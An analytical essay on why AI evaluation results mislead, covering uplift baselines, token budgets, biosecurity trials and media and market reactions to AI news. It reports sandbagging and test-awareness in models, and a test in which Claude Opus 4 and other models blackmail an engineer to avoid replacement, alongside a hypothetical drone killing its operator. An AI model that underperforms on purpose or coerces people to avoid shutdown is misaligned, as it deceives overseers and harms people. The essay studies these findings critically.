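A tester who measures only what people can do with a model's help, and not what they can do without it, will usually overstate the danger, because people can often do part of the task already. By 2023, several groups had found that they could get OpenAI's GPT-4 to give information about biological threats, which sounds alarming by itself. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial that compared people who had GPT-4 with people who had only the internet. While designing and running the trial, the company found that a quick internet search already turned up step-by-step methods and troubleshooting tips. Mouton, Lucas and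 Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study for the research organisation RAND, likewise found that the troubling answers they got from AI models generally matched what was on the internet.

The right baseline depends on the decision. Suppose a novice has a 30% chance of finishing a task with a search engine, 45% with last year's free model and 50% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 20 points over the search engine but only 5 points over the old model. The 20 points matter to a government considering safeguards on all such models, while the 5 points matter to one considering whether to withdraw the new model, since people would go back to the old one. A comparison with weaker models became part of the argument over the US government's withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026. Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also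 hide a large change. Six successive models that each add 5 points add 30 points together, though none of them looks alarming when it is released.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that used an older model as the baseline. METR randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Opus 4.6 or Anthropic's newer Fable 5, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for training AI models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. The pilot doesn't measure how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

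The way researchers express uplift can make it sound larger too. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate than novices without it, but accuracy was just over 17% with AI and about 5% without it, a ratio of only about 3.4. The larger figure appears to be a ratio of odds, where odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The absolute difference was about 12 percentage points. Uplift also varied so much between tests that running only one could have given a very different idea of the danger. On one coding task, access to AI raised the average score from 0.17 to 0.78, while on a long virology test the people without AI did slightly better, at 0.58 against 0.53.

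### Computing budgets

Weak elicitation usually makes a model look less capable than it is. To keep tests affordable, testers limit how long a model can work on each task, often by capping the number of tokens (fragments of words) it can read and write. Older models gained little from a higher limit because they tended to lose track of the task or fail to recover from mistakes.

In March 2026 AISI and the security company Irregular published evidence that this had changed. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, each ran some of its private hacking tasks with much higher limits than usual (50 million tokens per attempt at AISI and 1,000 rounds of action at Irregular). They also let the models condense their own history so that a long attempt would still fit into what a model can read at once. All the models did better with more tokens, but those released in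 November 2025 gained more than earlier ones. Recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only after the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

The success rate rose by about the same number of points each time the token budget doubled. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings, each worth about 5.4 points. If the trend continued, the model would need about 650 million tokens to reach 50%. A low token limit can therefore hide a lot of a model's ability, but measuring all of it may be very expensive.

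AISI's attempts at the higher token limit were inexpensive, averaging about $10 and never exceeding $60. Irregular suggests judging a task by its cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. At $10 an attempt and a 30% success rate, each success costs about $33. The cost per success is high when the limit is very low, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the limit rises, then climbs again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest point is a reasonable estimate of what an attacker would have to pay.

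A low early score is often only a lower bound, because the test may reach its token limit while the model is still improving. AISI's *More compute, more capability* recommends plotting each model's score against its token budget. If the curve is still rising when the test ends, the model can do better than its score. Raising the limit from 1 million tokens to 10 million improved scores on software engineering tests by about 25%, and raising it to 5 million improved scores on a set of mathematics and academic questions by about 22%. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. Testers therefore have to check whether the curve has levelled off for each kind of task.

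A low token limit hides a model's ability on long tasks first, because the tokens a model needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would need. AISI found that an hour of human work takes a model millions of tokens and a week takes billions. No model completed The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, with a limit below 30 million. With a limit of 10 million, presumably no model would have completed it, however many attempts it made. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found no sign that performance levelled off as the limit rose. Mythos Preview was still improving at its limit of 100 million tokens, and AISI expected it to do better with more.

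Token limits can also make scores hard to compare. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reported that Mythos Preview solved about 85% of AISI's apprentice-level hacking tasks and about 93% of the harder practitioner-level ones. The model had 2.5 million tokens for the easier tasks and 50 million for the harder ones, which probably explains why it scored higher on the harder tasks.

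The token budget affects estimates of progress as well. AISI's estimate of how fast hacking time horizons were doubling came from measurements that all used a limit of 2.5 million tokens. With 50 million, the trend for models from the past year is about 60% steeper, which would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to about 2.9. AISI's estimate barely changed when any one model was left out, but that check couldn't reveal the effect of a limit that applied to all of them.

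AISI made too few attempts to measure the success rates precisely, and it can't fully separate a model's skill from the quality of the software around it. It also notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue on all software engineering tasks.

### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model's safeguards can hide what it is able to do. Charnock and colleagues point out that outsiders who test only the commercial version run into these safeguards, and that usage limits may prevent them from making enough attempts. Such testing is adequate for measuring what an ordinary user can get from the model, but it understates what an attacker could get by bypassing the safeguards or stealing a copy that lacks them.

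Refusals affected both of the biological trials from January 2024. In the RAND study, one of the two AI models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the internet. In OpenAI's trial, the experts used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students used the ordinary version. About 10% of the students' conversations included a refusal or a technical error, compared with about 1% of the experts'. This may partly explain why the experts gained more from the model.

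A model may also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In experiments reported in 2025, some models deliberately gave wrong answers after reading that a high score would lead their developers to restrict them. Other work that year found that leading models could distinguish tests from ordinary use much better than chance. The International AI Safety Report warned in early 2026 that this was becoming more common and that developers might miss dangerous capabilities as a result.

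Higher budgets and more attempts don't solve the problem of sandbagging, because a model can deliberately underperform every time. Testers can read the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, or make the test look more like ordinary work. They can also train the model briefly on correct answers. If its score then rises by more than such brief training could explain, the model probably had the ability already. Nobody knows how often sandbagging has lowered a published score. A model that recognises a test may also act more carefully than it would in real use, which can give testers false reassurance about its behaviour.

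### Undefended targets

Simplified tests often inflate scores. AISI's test networks had no defenders and no security software. Even a modest defence could greatly reduce the success rate of a 32-step attack. If defenders had a 5% chance of noticing and removing the intruder at each step, about 19% of attacks would get through all 32 steps unnoticed. A model that completes the attack 30% of the time on an undefended network would then succeed about 6% of the time. With a 1% chance of detection at each step, it would succeed about 22% of the time.

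Tests of single skills exaggerate capability in a similar way. Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, each of which tests one skill. An attack that needed four such tasks in a row would succeed only about 28% of the time, if success on each were independent and the model could not retry.

The missing defenders make the range results overstate how well the model could attack well-protected companies, while the token limit makes them understate it. Nobody has measured the first error, so there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was "at least" able to attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. That seems about right to me, and it is worrying enough for the owners of such networks.

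### Leaked questions and special versions

If test questions appear in a model's training data, the model can remember the answers. Suppose that a share *q* of the questions has leaked, that the model gets all of those right, and that it would otherwise answer a share *a* correctly. Its score will be

*q* + (1 − *q*) × *a*

With *a* at 40% and *q* at 30%, the score is 58%. Adding more questions from the same source wouldn't lower it, but adding questions written after the model's training would. Leaks can also create false progress, since newer models have had more opportunity to learn the answers. Testers therefore have a good reason to keep their tasks private, as AISI does, although outsiders then can't check whether the tasks are any good.

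A company can also get a high score by tuning a version of its model for the test. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download, and announced that an experimental chat version had scored 1417 on LMArena, where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The score put Meta in second place. But Meta had tuned the experimental version for conversation, and people could not download it. LMArena said that Meta should have made this clearer, and LMArena changed its own rules. The released version came 32nd when LMArena ranked it.

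The score was for a different model from the one Meta released. The votes were real, and there were enough of them to make chance a minor problem. Researchers led by Shivalika Singh reported later that month that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on the site before the release, so choosing the best of many may also have inflated the result. Meta denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. The dispute was about which answers people liked, but the same mismatch matters for dangerous capabilities, because a company that tests a weaker version than it releases will get a falsely reassuring result.

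### Three trials of biological assistance

The best way to measure uplift is to give a randomly chosen group of people the model and compare them with the rest. The three trials below did this with very different tasks.

| Trial | Task | Participants | Effect of access to AI | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues, January 2024 | Plan an attack over seven weeks | 12 teams of three | 0.22 points lower on a 9-point scale | 95% interval from about −1.2 to +0.8 |
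| OpenAI, January 2024 | Answer five written tasks in up to five hours | 50 experts and 50 students | Accuracy higher by 0.88 points (experts) and 0.25 (students) on a 10-point scale | Not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | Laboratory work over eight weeks | 153 novices | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% without AI | 95% interval for the ratio from 0.24 to 2.62 |

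Mouton and colleagues ran their trial in the summer of 2023. They wrote four scenarios and gave each to three teams, one with only the internet and two that also had an AI model. Each team member could spend up to 80 hours on the plan. Experts in biology and security then scored each plan's biological and operational feasibility, and the researchers combined the two scores in a way that penalised plans that were weak in either area. One team scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, which gave it a combined score of 2.37.

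The interval in the table is calculated from the teams' published scores. With so few teams, the trial could reliably detect only differences of about 1.4 points or more. Differences between the teams affected scores more than access to AI did. The researchers also ran three extra teams with different backgrounds. One, whose members were skilled at bypassing safeguards, got the highest score, 5.24. But its success seems to have come from careful reading of scientific papers, and its plan skipped a formal review that had lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

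OpenAI had more participants and found small improvements in accuracy and completeness. Because it measured several outcomes on several tasks, it applied a correction that sets a stricter threshold for significance to avoid false positives. With ten comparisons, for instance, each p-value must be below 0.005 instead of 0.05. None of the differences met the stricter threshold. The difference in total accuracy would have been significant if OpenAI had tested only that, but the correction is meant to prevent picking one outcome after seeing the results. OpenAI also reasonably argued against relying on the correction, because standard methods are designed to avoid false alarms, and missing a dangerous capability may do much more harm than a false alarm.

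Neither trial involved laboratory work. The trial by Hong and colleagues at the research group Active Site did, and its results were less uniformly negative than the main comparison suggests. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, against 55% of those without (p = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80% and 63%, a statistically significant difference. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked across four tasks.

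These extra results are weaker evidence than the main comparison because there were many of them, the researchers chose some of the analyses afterwards, and looking only at people who stayed can distort a randomised trial if different kinds of people drop out of each group. Still, the results mostly point towards a modest benefit. The participants may have got less from the models than more experienced users would. They had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of those with AI never uploaded a picture, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

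### What "no significant difference" means

A result of "no significant difference" means the data are compatible with no effect, but they may also be compatible with a large one. To find out, a reader needs the confidence interval and some idea of how large an effect would matter.

In percentage points, the 95% interval for AI's effect in the Active Site trial runs from about 10 points worse to 7 points better. The researchers had planned the trial assuming that AI would add about 22 points, and a panel of experts and forecasters had predicted 15. The trial is good evidence against both figures, at least for novices using mid-2025 models on these tasks. But it can't rule out an uplift of 5 points, which matters if an uplift that small would be dangerous.

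The trial's chance of missing a real effect leads to a similar conclusion. It would have missed a doubling of the odds of success 64% of the time. With no effect at all, it would correctly have found nothing about 95% of the time. Someone who thought beforehand that a doubling and no effect were equally likely should, on learning only that the result was not significant, put the chance of a doubling at

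0.64 / (0.64 + 0.95) ≈ 0.40

which is not far below 50%. For a tripling of the odds, which the trial had a 73% chance of detecting, the same calculation gives about 22%. A careful reader should therefore have become somewhat less worried, and apparently many did. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), said that the result had surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk "somewhat".

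Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, went further, quoting the RAND researchers as concluding that AI models "do not increase the risk" of a biological attack by a non-state actor. Walsh thought this might be an overstatement because the study had looked only at planning, and made a similar criticism of OpenAI's conclusion. The RAND report was more careful in places, saying that attack planning was "currently" beyond the models and recommending watching future ones. Its data support the narrower claim that the models did not bring the average plan close to satisfactory. The teams with only the internet averaged 3.5 out of 9, so even an effect at the top of the interval would raise the average to about 4.3, well short of the 7 at which the researchers considered a plan satisfactory. But a low average is only limited reassurance, because a single unusually good plan could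 be enough for an attack.

RAND later published a very different assessment. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argued from examples that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. The warning is serious, but such examples don't show how much those users could have done without a model.

### What later work changed

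Readers of the Active Site result disagreed about why AI had helped so little. Some took it as confirmation that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people get only from experience. If so, better chatbots might not help novices much. Others thought the mid-2025 models just weren't good enough.

For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task they looked at required people to choose the right DNA fragments from a supplied set, pick a method for joining them and then do the work by hand. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials, and 56 of those chose correctly according to the original analysis. Only 12 succeeded at the task, which made the practical work look like the main obstacle.

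But many of the 56 had requested several fragments, including wrong ones, and the notebooks recorded what they used. In their last attempts, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination and another four used a wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate for the practical step was therefore 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

The 41% may be too high for novices in general, since people who chose correctly were probably more careful or more able than those who didn't. The counts also cover only the people with AI, so they don't measure uplift. Even so, they weaken the argument that hands-on skill was the main barrier. The models often gave wrong advice on a step that needed no laboratory skill, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made several of these mistakes. The newer models also handled badly written questions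 better, which matters a lot for novices. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) warns more generally against relying on inexperience for protection, because the simplest ways to misuse biology need only basic laboratory skills.

A new trial with current models would best settle the question, but trials are slow. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. METR reports that finding capable staff was a greater obstacle than the money. The METR author proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies run on each model. This would work only where a company can still tighten its safeguards after a release, so it wouldn't help with a model that anyone can download.

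Even if the next trial found a much larger uplift, the danger wouldn't necessarily rise by the same amount. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters considered a repeat of the trial in which AI made novices five times as successful. They associated that result with a doubling of the chance of a human-caused outbreak.

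## How leaks and viral demonstrations move headlines and markets

A test result holds for a particular model with particular tools in a particular scenario. Testers usually describe these conditions in a technical report, which can run to more than a hundred pages. A company's announcement includes a few of them, a headline has room for one at most, and a share price can't convey any because it is a single number.

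Losing the conditions matters because many tests measure how often a model does something once the conditions are in place, while the public wants to know how often it will happen at all. Roughly,

chance in ordinary use = chance that the conditions arise × chance of the behaviour when they do

Suppose a model misbehaves in 84% of runs of a scenario that comes up in one conversation in a million. It then misbehaves in fewer than one conversation in a million, but a reader who sees only the 84% will think the misbehavior is far more common. Even the lower rate isn't necessarily reassuring, since a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have 84 cases a day.

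### Claude Opus 4 and the blackmailed engineer

The 84% figure comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic published on May 22, 2025. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. The researchers gave it emails implying that a new AI system would soon replace it and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. They also told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. The model often threatened to reveal the affair unless the engineer called off the replacement. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails said that the new system was more capable and shared the model's values.

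Anthropic had built the scenario to draw out blackmail. The model could either blackmail a fictional engineer or accept being replaced. When it had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to decision-makers.

TechCrunch's headline that day was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline". Someone who read only the headline could easily think that Anthropic's staff had tried to switch the model off and that it had blackmailed one of them. The article repeated the conditions from the system card, mentioning the fictional company and explaining that Anthropic had designed the test to make blackmail a last resort. The headline, which is the part that people share, left these conditions out.

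Some readers made the opposite mistake and dismissed the result as a stunt. In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study that tested 16 models from several developers in a similar scenario. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, so the behaviour wasn't limited to one model. Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded it was being tested. A model's statement about what it believes is weak evidence, but this result is hard to explain if the model was only playing along with an obvious test.

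Anthropic knew of no case of blackmail by a model outside a test. The evidence supported the company's modest recommendation to be careful about giving a model sensitive information and the power to act on it without a person watching, but not the belief that models were already blackmailing people.

### A drone experiment that nobody ran

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London about a drone simulation that, unlike the blackmail runs, never took place. In his account, the drone earned points for destroying missile sites, but a human operator had to approve each strike. When the operator refused, the drone lost points, so it killed the operator. After its trainers penalised that, it destroyed the communication tower that the operator used to reach it.

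The story took about a week to become news, and it changed at each step.

| Step | Version of the story |
|---|---|
| Origin | A thought experiment from outside the military |
| Hamilton's talk | "We were training it in simulation" |
| The Society's written summary | "One simulated test" |
| Headlines on June 1 and 2 | An AI drone went rogue and killed its operator in a US Air Force test |

An Air Force spokeswoman, Ann Stefanek, then denied that the service had run any such simulation. Hamilton told the Society that he had misspoken and said, "We've never run that experiment". There was therefore no test setup to compare with the public account. Journalists could have noticed this earlier, because the summary didn't say which simulator or AI system the Air Force had used, when the test had happened or how many times the drone had attacked.

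Hamilton still called the outcome plausible, and reasonably so. If points come only from destroying missile sites, an operator who forbids strikes keeps the drone from scoring, and researchers have often seen AI systems in real simulations exploit badly designed scoring. But a thought experiment can only show that a failure is possible. The headlines presented it as an observation, which would have been much stronger evidence.

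### Moltbook

In late January 2026, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht opened Moltbook, an online forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. Within days, screenshots circulated in which agents appeared to found a religion, complain about their owners and discuss how to talk without humans listening. Many people took these as signs of how AI agents behave when left to themselves.

The security company Wiz soon found that Moltbook's database was open to anyone. It listed about 1.5 million agents but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Moltbook had no way to check that a poster was an AI, and a person could post as an "agent" with one simple command. The researcher Ning Li later used the timing of posts to distinguish autonomous agents from human intervention, since agents running on their own check in at regular intervals and a person's intervention disrupts that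 pattern. None of the viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Timing can't prove who wrote a post, and plenty of agents did post on the site by themselves. But the screenshots showed the strangest of a very large number of posts, and people had probably written or prompted many of the ones shown. The screenshots are therefore nearly worthless as evidence about unprompted behaviour. The open database, which exposed the agents' login keys, was a stronger reason for concern but got less attention.

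### The Mythos leak

*Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), a Fortune article, traces the March 2026 leak to the publishing software for Anthropic's website, which made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it as private. Anthropic had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open. Many were old banners and logos, but they included plans for a retreat for European chief executives and a draft blog post about an unreleased model. Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge found and reviewed the material. After Fortune told Anthropic on March 26, Anthropic closed off access. The company blamed human error and said that its AI tools had played no part.

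Fortune published the story that night. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in the draft that the model, called both Claude Mythos and Capybara, got "dramatically higher scores" than Claude Opus 4.6 on tests of coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity. Anthropic also called the model "far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities." It expected later models to exploit software flaws faster than defenders could respond, so it planned to give defenders early access to this one.

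Nolan quoted no scores, so investors didn't have even a preliminary evaluation result, only a seller's description of one in what looked like a product launch page. Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and called it "a step change", which made the story more credible but added no data.

The article appeared at 10:27 p.m. in New York, so most investors could not react until Friday, March 27. Published figures for that day differ mainly because reporters took them at different times. Kumaresan (2026), in *CRWD, PANW, OKTA, ZS Stocks Tumble*, reported that the security companies CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were down 5% late in the morning. Maliarenko and Saifutdinova, relaying Bloomberg's coverage for Oninvest, reported the day's lows, with CrowdStrike down 7.8%, Palo Alto 8.2% and Zscaler 9.5%. The Global X Cybersecurity ETF, a fund that holds about 30 companies in the industry,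 was down 6.1% at that stage. By the close, the three companies had each lost more than 5% and the fund had lost 4.5%, ending at its lowest close since November 2023, according to Bloomberg figures relayed in VPNCentral's *Cybersecurity stocks slide after report says Anthropic is testing a more powerful*.

Anthropic had warned about attackers, but investors seem to have sold for a reason that wasn't in the draft. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access to its*, attributed the fall to fear that capable AI would undermine demand for security products. The same fear had already hit these shares in February, when Anthropic launched a tool that scans code for flaws. But more attacks would normally be a reason to buy more protection. Todd Weller of the investment bank Stephens said that investors were misinterpreting the news, and PYMNTS's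 *Concerns About AI Model Capabilities Drive Down Cybersecurity Stocks* mentions two analysts who told Bloomberg much the same.

Other analysts thought there was little news. In a note relayed by the stockbroker Hargreaves Lansdown, the bank Berenberg expected "incremental advances" and pointed out that Claude could already look for flaws in code. This view proved too relaxed, since within two weeks Anthropic was reporting that the model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws.

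### Separating the news from the rest of the market

The US stock market fell on March 27. Reuters' *US stocks hit lowest close in over six months* (2026) attributed the fall to the war between the United States and Iran, which had pushed up the price of oil. Some of the 4.5% drop would therefore have happened without the leak, and an event study is the usual way to estimate how much.

The method compares a share's return on the day with the return it would normally have had, given what the market did. The analyst first takes a period before the news, often 100 to 250 trading days, and fits a line:

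expected return = *a* + *b* × market return

Here *a* is the share's average drift and *b* is how strongly it moves with the market. A share with a *b* of 1.2 typically falls 1.2% when the market falls 1%. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the expected one. On March 27 the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost 1.7%. If the security fund had a *b* of 1.2 and no drift, its expected return was −2.0% and its abnormal return was

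−4.5 − (−2.0) = −2.5 percentage points

A simpler version subtracts a benchmark's return directly. The result depends a good deal on which benchmark is used, as the table shows with closing figures from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026).

| Benchmark | Its change on March 27 | Security fund's extra fall |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.7% | 2.8 points |
| Nasdaq Composite (many technology companies) | −2.2% | 2.3 points |
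| iShares software fund | −3.6% | 0.9 points |

The software fund is the closest match, since security companies mostly sell software. But it holds some of the same security companies, and investors may have sold other software shares because of the leak, so subtracting its fall could remove part of the leak's effect. Using the S&P 500 instead leaves in the effect of whatever else was hurting software companies that day. The leak therefore probably accounts for between 0.9 and 2.8 points of the fall, or at least a fifth but less than two thirds of it.

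Shares also move for no obvious reason, so the analyst compares the abnormal return with the share's usual unexplained daily movement. An abnormal return of −2.5 points is significant at the 5% level only if the standard deviation of that movement is below about 1.3 points (2.5 divided by 1.96). It could well have been higher in a month as turbulent as March 2026.

The timing adds some evidence that the leak mattered, because security shares fell hard relative to the market and began to recover the same day. The fund was down 6.1% at one point but closed down 4.5%, while the wider market's losses grew through the session.

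Even a perfect estimate of the abnormal return would measure only the size of the reaction. Judging whether it was too large also requires knowing what size would have been right. An extra fall of 2.8% would have been justified if there was a one-in-ten chance that AI would wipe out 28% of the sector's value, and in March 2026 nobody could rule out those odds.

### Did security shares recover?

Economists test for overreaction by checking how a share performs after the initial sell-off. If investors sold too much, the share should later beat the market as they notice their mistake. If they sold too little, it should keep drifting down. If they got it right, its later abnormal returns should average about zero. This reversal test needs a window chosen in advance, because a share that swings up and down will pass over some periods and fail over others.

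Whether security shares appear to have recovered from the leak depends on the window measured. TradingPedia (2026), reposting a report from Investing.com, wrote on April 3 that another security fund, run by iShares, had dropped about 4% on the leak and had already recovered the loss. On April 9, two days after the official announcement of Mythos Preview, security shares fell again, according to CRN's *Software, Cybersecurity Stocks Drop Despite Anthropic AI Collaboration*. The initial drop would therefore look fully reversed over a one-week window but might not look reversed at all over two weeks.

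Security stocks made a large recovery over longer periods. Privette (2026), in *When AI Speaks, Do Cyber Stocks Listen?*, tracked 13 large security companies. They were down 25.6% for the year at one point in April but up 64.4% by November 2, when the S&P 500 was up 10.0%. The Global X fund was up 23% for the year in early June, according to a Bloomberg article republished by Advisor Perspectives (2026). It had been down about 20% for the year on the day after the leak, so it gained roughly 50% in just over two months. The Nasdaq gained about a third over the same period, so most of the fund's recovery was part of a general rise in technology shares. The rest was still several times the fund's extra fall on March 27.

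"People came to their senses," Jordan Klein of Mizuho Securities told Bloomberg. But in those two months, Anthropic also gave several security companies early access to the model, and Fortinet raised its forecast and its stock jumped 20% in a day. Privette warns that the timing of events on a chart doesn't prove what caused a price move.

The recovery was also uneven. CrowdStrike and Palo Alto account for 47.4 of the 64.4 points in Privette's figure, partly because the index starts with the same number of shares in each company, which gives expensive shares more weight. In June more than a third of the companies in the Global X fund were still down for the year. Zscaler, Rapid7 and Digital Arts had lost between 36% and 46%.

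A rising price doesn't show whether the original claim was true. Anthropic's claim to be well ahead in hacking, for example, partly held up. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon did about as well as the older checkpoint of Mythos Preview, and only the newer checkpoint was clearly ahead of the trend.

The evidence so far gives less support to the investors' conclusion that companies would buy less security. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cybersecurity Goes Vertical* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike's revenue in the quarter to the end of April was 25.6% higher than a year earlier. Palo Alto's rose 31.1% to $3.0 billion, or about 14% without the $388 million from companies it had recently bought. These figures cover only five weeks after the leak, and most customers pay by subscription, so many departures couldn't have appeared yet even if some customers had decided to leave. Privette explains the later boom by arguing that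 finding a flaw is now the easy part. Companies still have to approve a fix, install it and check that it worked, and AI is producing more software for them to protect.

I think the fall on March 27 was more a misreading than an overreaction. An extra loss of one to three points was a fairly small response to a company's statement that its new model was a serious hacking threat. Investors were more wrong about the direction of the move than its size, at least for the largest security companies. The slide in April was much deeper and is stronger evidence that the shares had fallen too far.

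### DeepSeek and $600 billion

A much larger fall had come a year earlier. On January 20, 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model anyone could download, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and coding tests. On January 27, shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, fell 17%. The company lost nearly $600 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss for any company.

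The number in most headlines was the cost. People wrote that DeepSeek had built R1 for less than $6 million, when American companies were spending billions. The figure comes from DeepSeek's report on V3, the earlier model from which it made R1. The company had used 2.788 million hours of chip time and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million

DeepSeek said explicitly that the $5.6 million covered only V3's official training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the price of the chips and the cost of turning V3 into R1, which DeepSeek later put at about $294,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over the years. The $5.6 million was therefore not comparable to an American company's total budget.

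An event study works better here than for the Mythos leak because the effect was so large. The S&P 500 fell 1.5% that day. If Nvidia normally moved twice as much as the index, its expected return was −3% and its abnormal return was about −14 percentage points, far beyond an ordinary day's variation. This understates the effect of the news, because Nvidia's own fall caused most of the index's decline. Nvidia made up roughly 6.5% of the index and accounted for about 1.1 of the 1.5 percentage points. The Dow Jones index, which has fewer technology companies, rose.

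Nvidia's shares rose 8.9% the next day, recovering more than two fifths of the loss. By late February they were within 2% of their price before the drop. They fell again in the spring, when new American tariffs brought down the whole market, and passed their pre-drop price in June. In July Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion.

DeepSeek's R1 was about as good as the company had reported, and the reported cost was accurate for what it covered. Investors drew the wrong conclusion from this, as they did with Mythos. They feared that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips, but cheaper AI also encourages people to use more of it, and the large technology companies increased their spending. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2025 was $44.1 billion, 69% more than a year earlier.

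DeepSeek had published the $5.6 million figure in December 2024, a month before the crash, and that delay is hard to explain if prices respond to information. The economists Gur Huberman and Tomer Regev documented a similar delay in a 2001 paper about EntreMed, a small biotechnology company. In May 1998 the New York Times put EntreMed's cancer research on its front page, and the shares rose from about $12 to $52 in one trading day. The journal Nature had published the same findings more than five months earlier, and the Times had covered them then.

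The DeepSeek case is less clear-cut than EntreMed because some of the information was new. During the week after R1's release, many outsiders tried the model and found that it worked, and over the weekend DeepSeek's app became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. But investors could infer little from either about how many chips the world would buy. Of the market moves discussed here, this is the best candidate for investor overreaction, because the fall was huge, much of the information was old, and a careful reader of DeepSeek's own report could have corrected the main misunderstanding that day.

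### The report that 95% of companies got nothing

Investors can also be too quick to believe that AI is failing. In July 2025, *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a report from the NANDA project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that "95% of organizations are getting zero return" on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and code). The report labelled its findings preliminary, and the only reviewer it listed was one of its own authors.

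The study drew on a review of over 300 publicly disclosed AI projects, interviews with people at 52 organisations and 153 survey responses from senior leaders at four conferences. The 95% figure comes from a chart of how far organisations had got with two kinds of tool.

| | Investigated | Tried in a pilot | Successfully implemented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom or task-specific AI tools | 60% | 20% | 5% |
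| General chatbots such as ChatGPT | 80% | 50% | 40% |

The 95% failure rate includes the 40% of organisations that never looked into a custom tool and another 40% that looked into one but didn't try it. Of the 20% that ran a pilot, a quarter succeeded, so the failure rate for pilots was 75%. About 80% of organisations that piloted general chatbots went on to use them. "Zero return" also overstates the evidence, because the researchers counted a custom tool as a success only if users or executives had reported a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. A company with a small or unmeasured benefit counted as a failure.

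The 5% figure is shaky. If it refers to the 52 organisations in the interviews, it represents about three of them, and the 95% confidence interval for 3 out of 52 runs from about 1% to 16%. Challapally and colleagues admit that sample sizes varied, that definitions of success might differ between organisations and that the figures were only "directionally accurate". These warnings appear several pages after the 95% figure.

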